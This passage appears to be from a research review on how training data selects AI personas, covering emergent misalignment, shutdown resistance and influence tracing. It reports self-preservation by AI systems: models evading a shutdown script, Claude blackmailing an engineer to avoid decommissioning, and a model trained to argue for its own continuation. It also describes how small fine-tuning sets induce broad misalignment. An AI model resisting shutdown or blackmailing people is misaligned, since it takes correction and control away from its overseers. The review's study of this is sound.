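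More bad medical advice barely changes the probability, because someone who is bad only at medicine would give it too. But after bad advice on four subjects, the 0.05 becomes 0.05⁴ and the probability is over 99.9%. The examples only have to make one existing character much more likely than the others, without having to teach recklessness.

On this account, a fixed amount of bad data should do more damage if it covers more subjects. Nadaf tested this with about 230,000 tokens of bad examples, either from one subject or divided among four, and concluded that spreading them out increases misalignment, but the evidence is thin. His main measure is the log-probability of misaligned answers written in advance, which rose by 128 nats with the mixture of four subjects. It rose by 116 when he trained on each part separately and added up the parameter changes, and by 115 with an equally varied mixture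 of good advice. Most of the rise therefore has nothing to do with the advice being bad, and combining the parts in training accounts for about a tenth of the total. When Nadaf also took into account the probability of aligned answers, the comparison with the separately trained parts reversed.

The model's answers were misaligned 26.9% of the time after training on four subjects and 15.4% of the time on average after training on one, but the difference wasn't statistically reliable. Training on a mixture of only two subjects, programming and finance, produced a higher rate of 41.0%.

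Marks and colleagues describe stronger evidence for selection. Fine-tuning on insecure code doesn't cause emergent misalignment if the prompts explicitly ask for such code. This would make sense if the model infers what kind of character is answering, since writing insecure code on request isn't a sign of malice. The content of the answers alone can't easily explain the difference.

They also report that when they gave Claude Opus 4 the start of a sentence about hiding its secret goal, it filled in the goal as making paperclips. The model's developers are very unlikely to have rewarded that goal, so it presumably comes from pretraining text about dangerous AI. But the opening words already implied a secret goal, so the completion shows which goal the model associates with such a character, not what the assistant normally pursues.

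The evidence that a small later training set can select a persona is stronger than the evidence that many pretraining documents build it. Paulo and colleagues produced broad misalignment with 295 fine-tuning examples, and de la Fuente and Conmy made a small model argue for its own continuation with 1,362. Nobody has counted the pretraining documents behind a persona, but persona directions appear early in training, which is indirect evidence that these documents are numerous and ordinary.

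The two stages also overlap. Stories and articles changed the models' behaviour even when researchers added them at the very end of pretraining or, as in the Claude experiments, afterwards. Text that builds or modifies a persona therefore doesn't have to come early or make up much of the corpus.

Adding good characters to the training text also doesn't remove the bad ones. Tice and colleagues found that their extra 1% of text didn't prevent emergent misalignment when they later fine-tuned the model on narrow harmful data. The hypothesis can explain this, because the bad characters could still be selected. But it can explain the opposite result almost as easily, which limits what we could learn from either.

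### Avoiding shutdown to finish a task

A model that isn't imitating anyone might also resist shutdown, because it can't finish a task once it is off. Thorstad (2026) examines this argument in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. Philosophers call it instrumental convergence, the idea that staying in operation helps with almost any goal.

Suppose an agent cares only about finishing a task, and someone is 90% likely to switch it off first. Tampering with the off switch would cut that risk to 10%, raising the agent's chance of finishing from 10% to 90%. So it tampers, even though it doesn't care about its own survival. Elliott Thornley proved a more general theorem, which Thorstad discusses. Under certain assumptions, an agent that prefers the outcome it expects if nobody presses the off switch will reliably try to prevent anyone from pressing it.

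One of those assumptions is that the agent doesn't care whether it has tampered with the button. Thorstad points out that real systems may have several goals, including respect for what people want. In the example, tampering gains the agent 80% of the value of finishing the task. If obeying the shutdown request is worth more to it than that, it leaves the button alone. If this argument is right, resistance should depend heavily on how a model weighs its task against its instructions.

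An experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, which Thorstad summarises, fits this prediction. The researchers gave 13 models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, managed to continue between 88% and 95% of the time.

When the researchers told the models to comply with shutdown requests, resistance fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance fell to 2% only when they told it that shutdown had priority over everything else. Most of the other ten models showed little resistance, so the result applies mainly to a few systems.

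A team at Google DeepMind then made the instructions even clearer by telling three models exactly how to let the shutdown happen. The resistance disappeared, even when the models learned that they would be wiped and replaced. The models also complied every time when the shutdown came after they had finished the problems. If self-preservation had caused the resistance, finishing the problems should have made no difference. *When AI Says It Feels* (Ishikawa, Ikeda and Ohba, 2026) cites further work that explains shutdown resistance in the same way.

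The conflict between instructions in the experiment could easily hide any weaker preference that models may have for staying in operation. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes to avoid this problem by looking for logical inconsistencies in a model's decisions.

Task pursuit explains the mathematics experiment well, but it doesn't easily explain why changing the AI's name in the Claude experiments changed its behaviour when the task and incentives stayed the same. The two explanations are compatible. Before blackmailing the engineer, Claude often reasoned that being decommissioned would prevent it from achieving its goal. This reasoning fits both instrumental convergence and the way a computer in a thriller would think.

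We can't tell from a model's stated reasons which explanation is right. De la Fuente and Conmy's training answers gave unfinished work and lost context as reasons for keeping the assistant running. A model trained on them will cite its tasks because it has learned to talk that way, whether or not those tasks affect what it does.

### Rewards for solving problems

Another possibility is that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers teaches models to get round obstacles, including shutdown. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) attributes this suggestion to researchers at Palisade, the organisation that ran the mathematics experiment. It is plausible, because a model that stops when a script interferes with its work will solve fewer problems and earn less reward, but it remains a hypothesis. A direct test would measure shutdown resistance in the same model before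 and after such training.

Ishikawa and colleagues used reinforcement learning to change how models talk about themselves. They trained five small models on 90 questions, such as whether the model wants to continue existing or fears death, and rewarded more human-like answers. The models then gave such answers more often. Because the reward favoured these answers directly, the result doesn't show that rewards for mathematics or coding would have the same effect.

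In one study, researchers fine-tuned models to claim to be conscious. The models, particularly GPT-4.1, then expressed sadness about being shut down, although the fine-tuning data included no such statements. Rewards for finishing tasks don't explain this, but it is easier to understand if claiming consciousness selects a character who would also mind being switched off.

### Tracing all three kinds of output together

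None of the studies above systematically compares factual, reasoning and behavioural queries over one corpus with one measure. The 2023 study comes closest. It traced all three types with the same method, but it used only a handful of each and didn't correct for the information content of the completions. Ruis and colleagues made that correction but left out behaviour. The 2026 persona studies measure changes in behaviour or activations, which can't be converted into influence per nat.

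The models and synthetic documents that Tice and colleagues released would suit such a comparison, because the models differ mainly in a known set of documents. If influence scores for the better-behaved model's choices did not pick out those documents, the scores would be missing a cause that the training runs have already demonstrated. If they did, the distribution of scores could show whether the change came from a few thousand documents or several million. Tice and colleagues list tracing alignment to particular pretraining data as future work.
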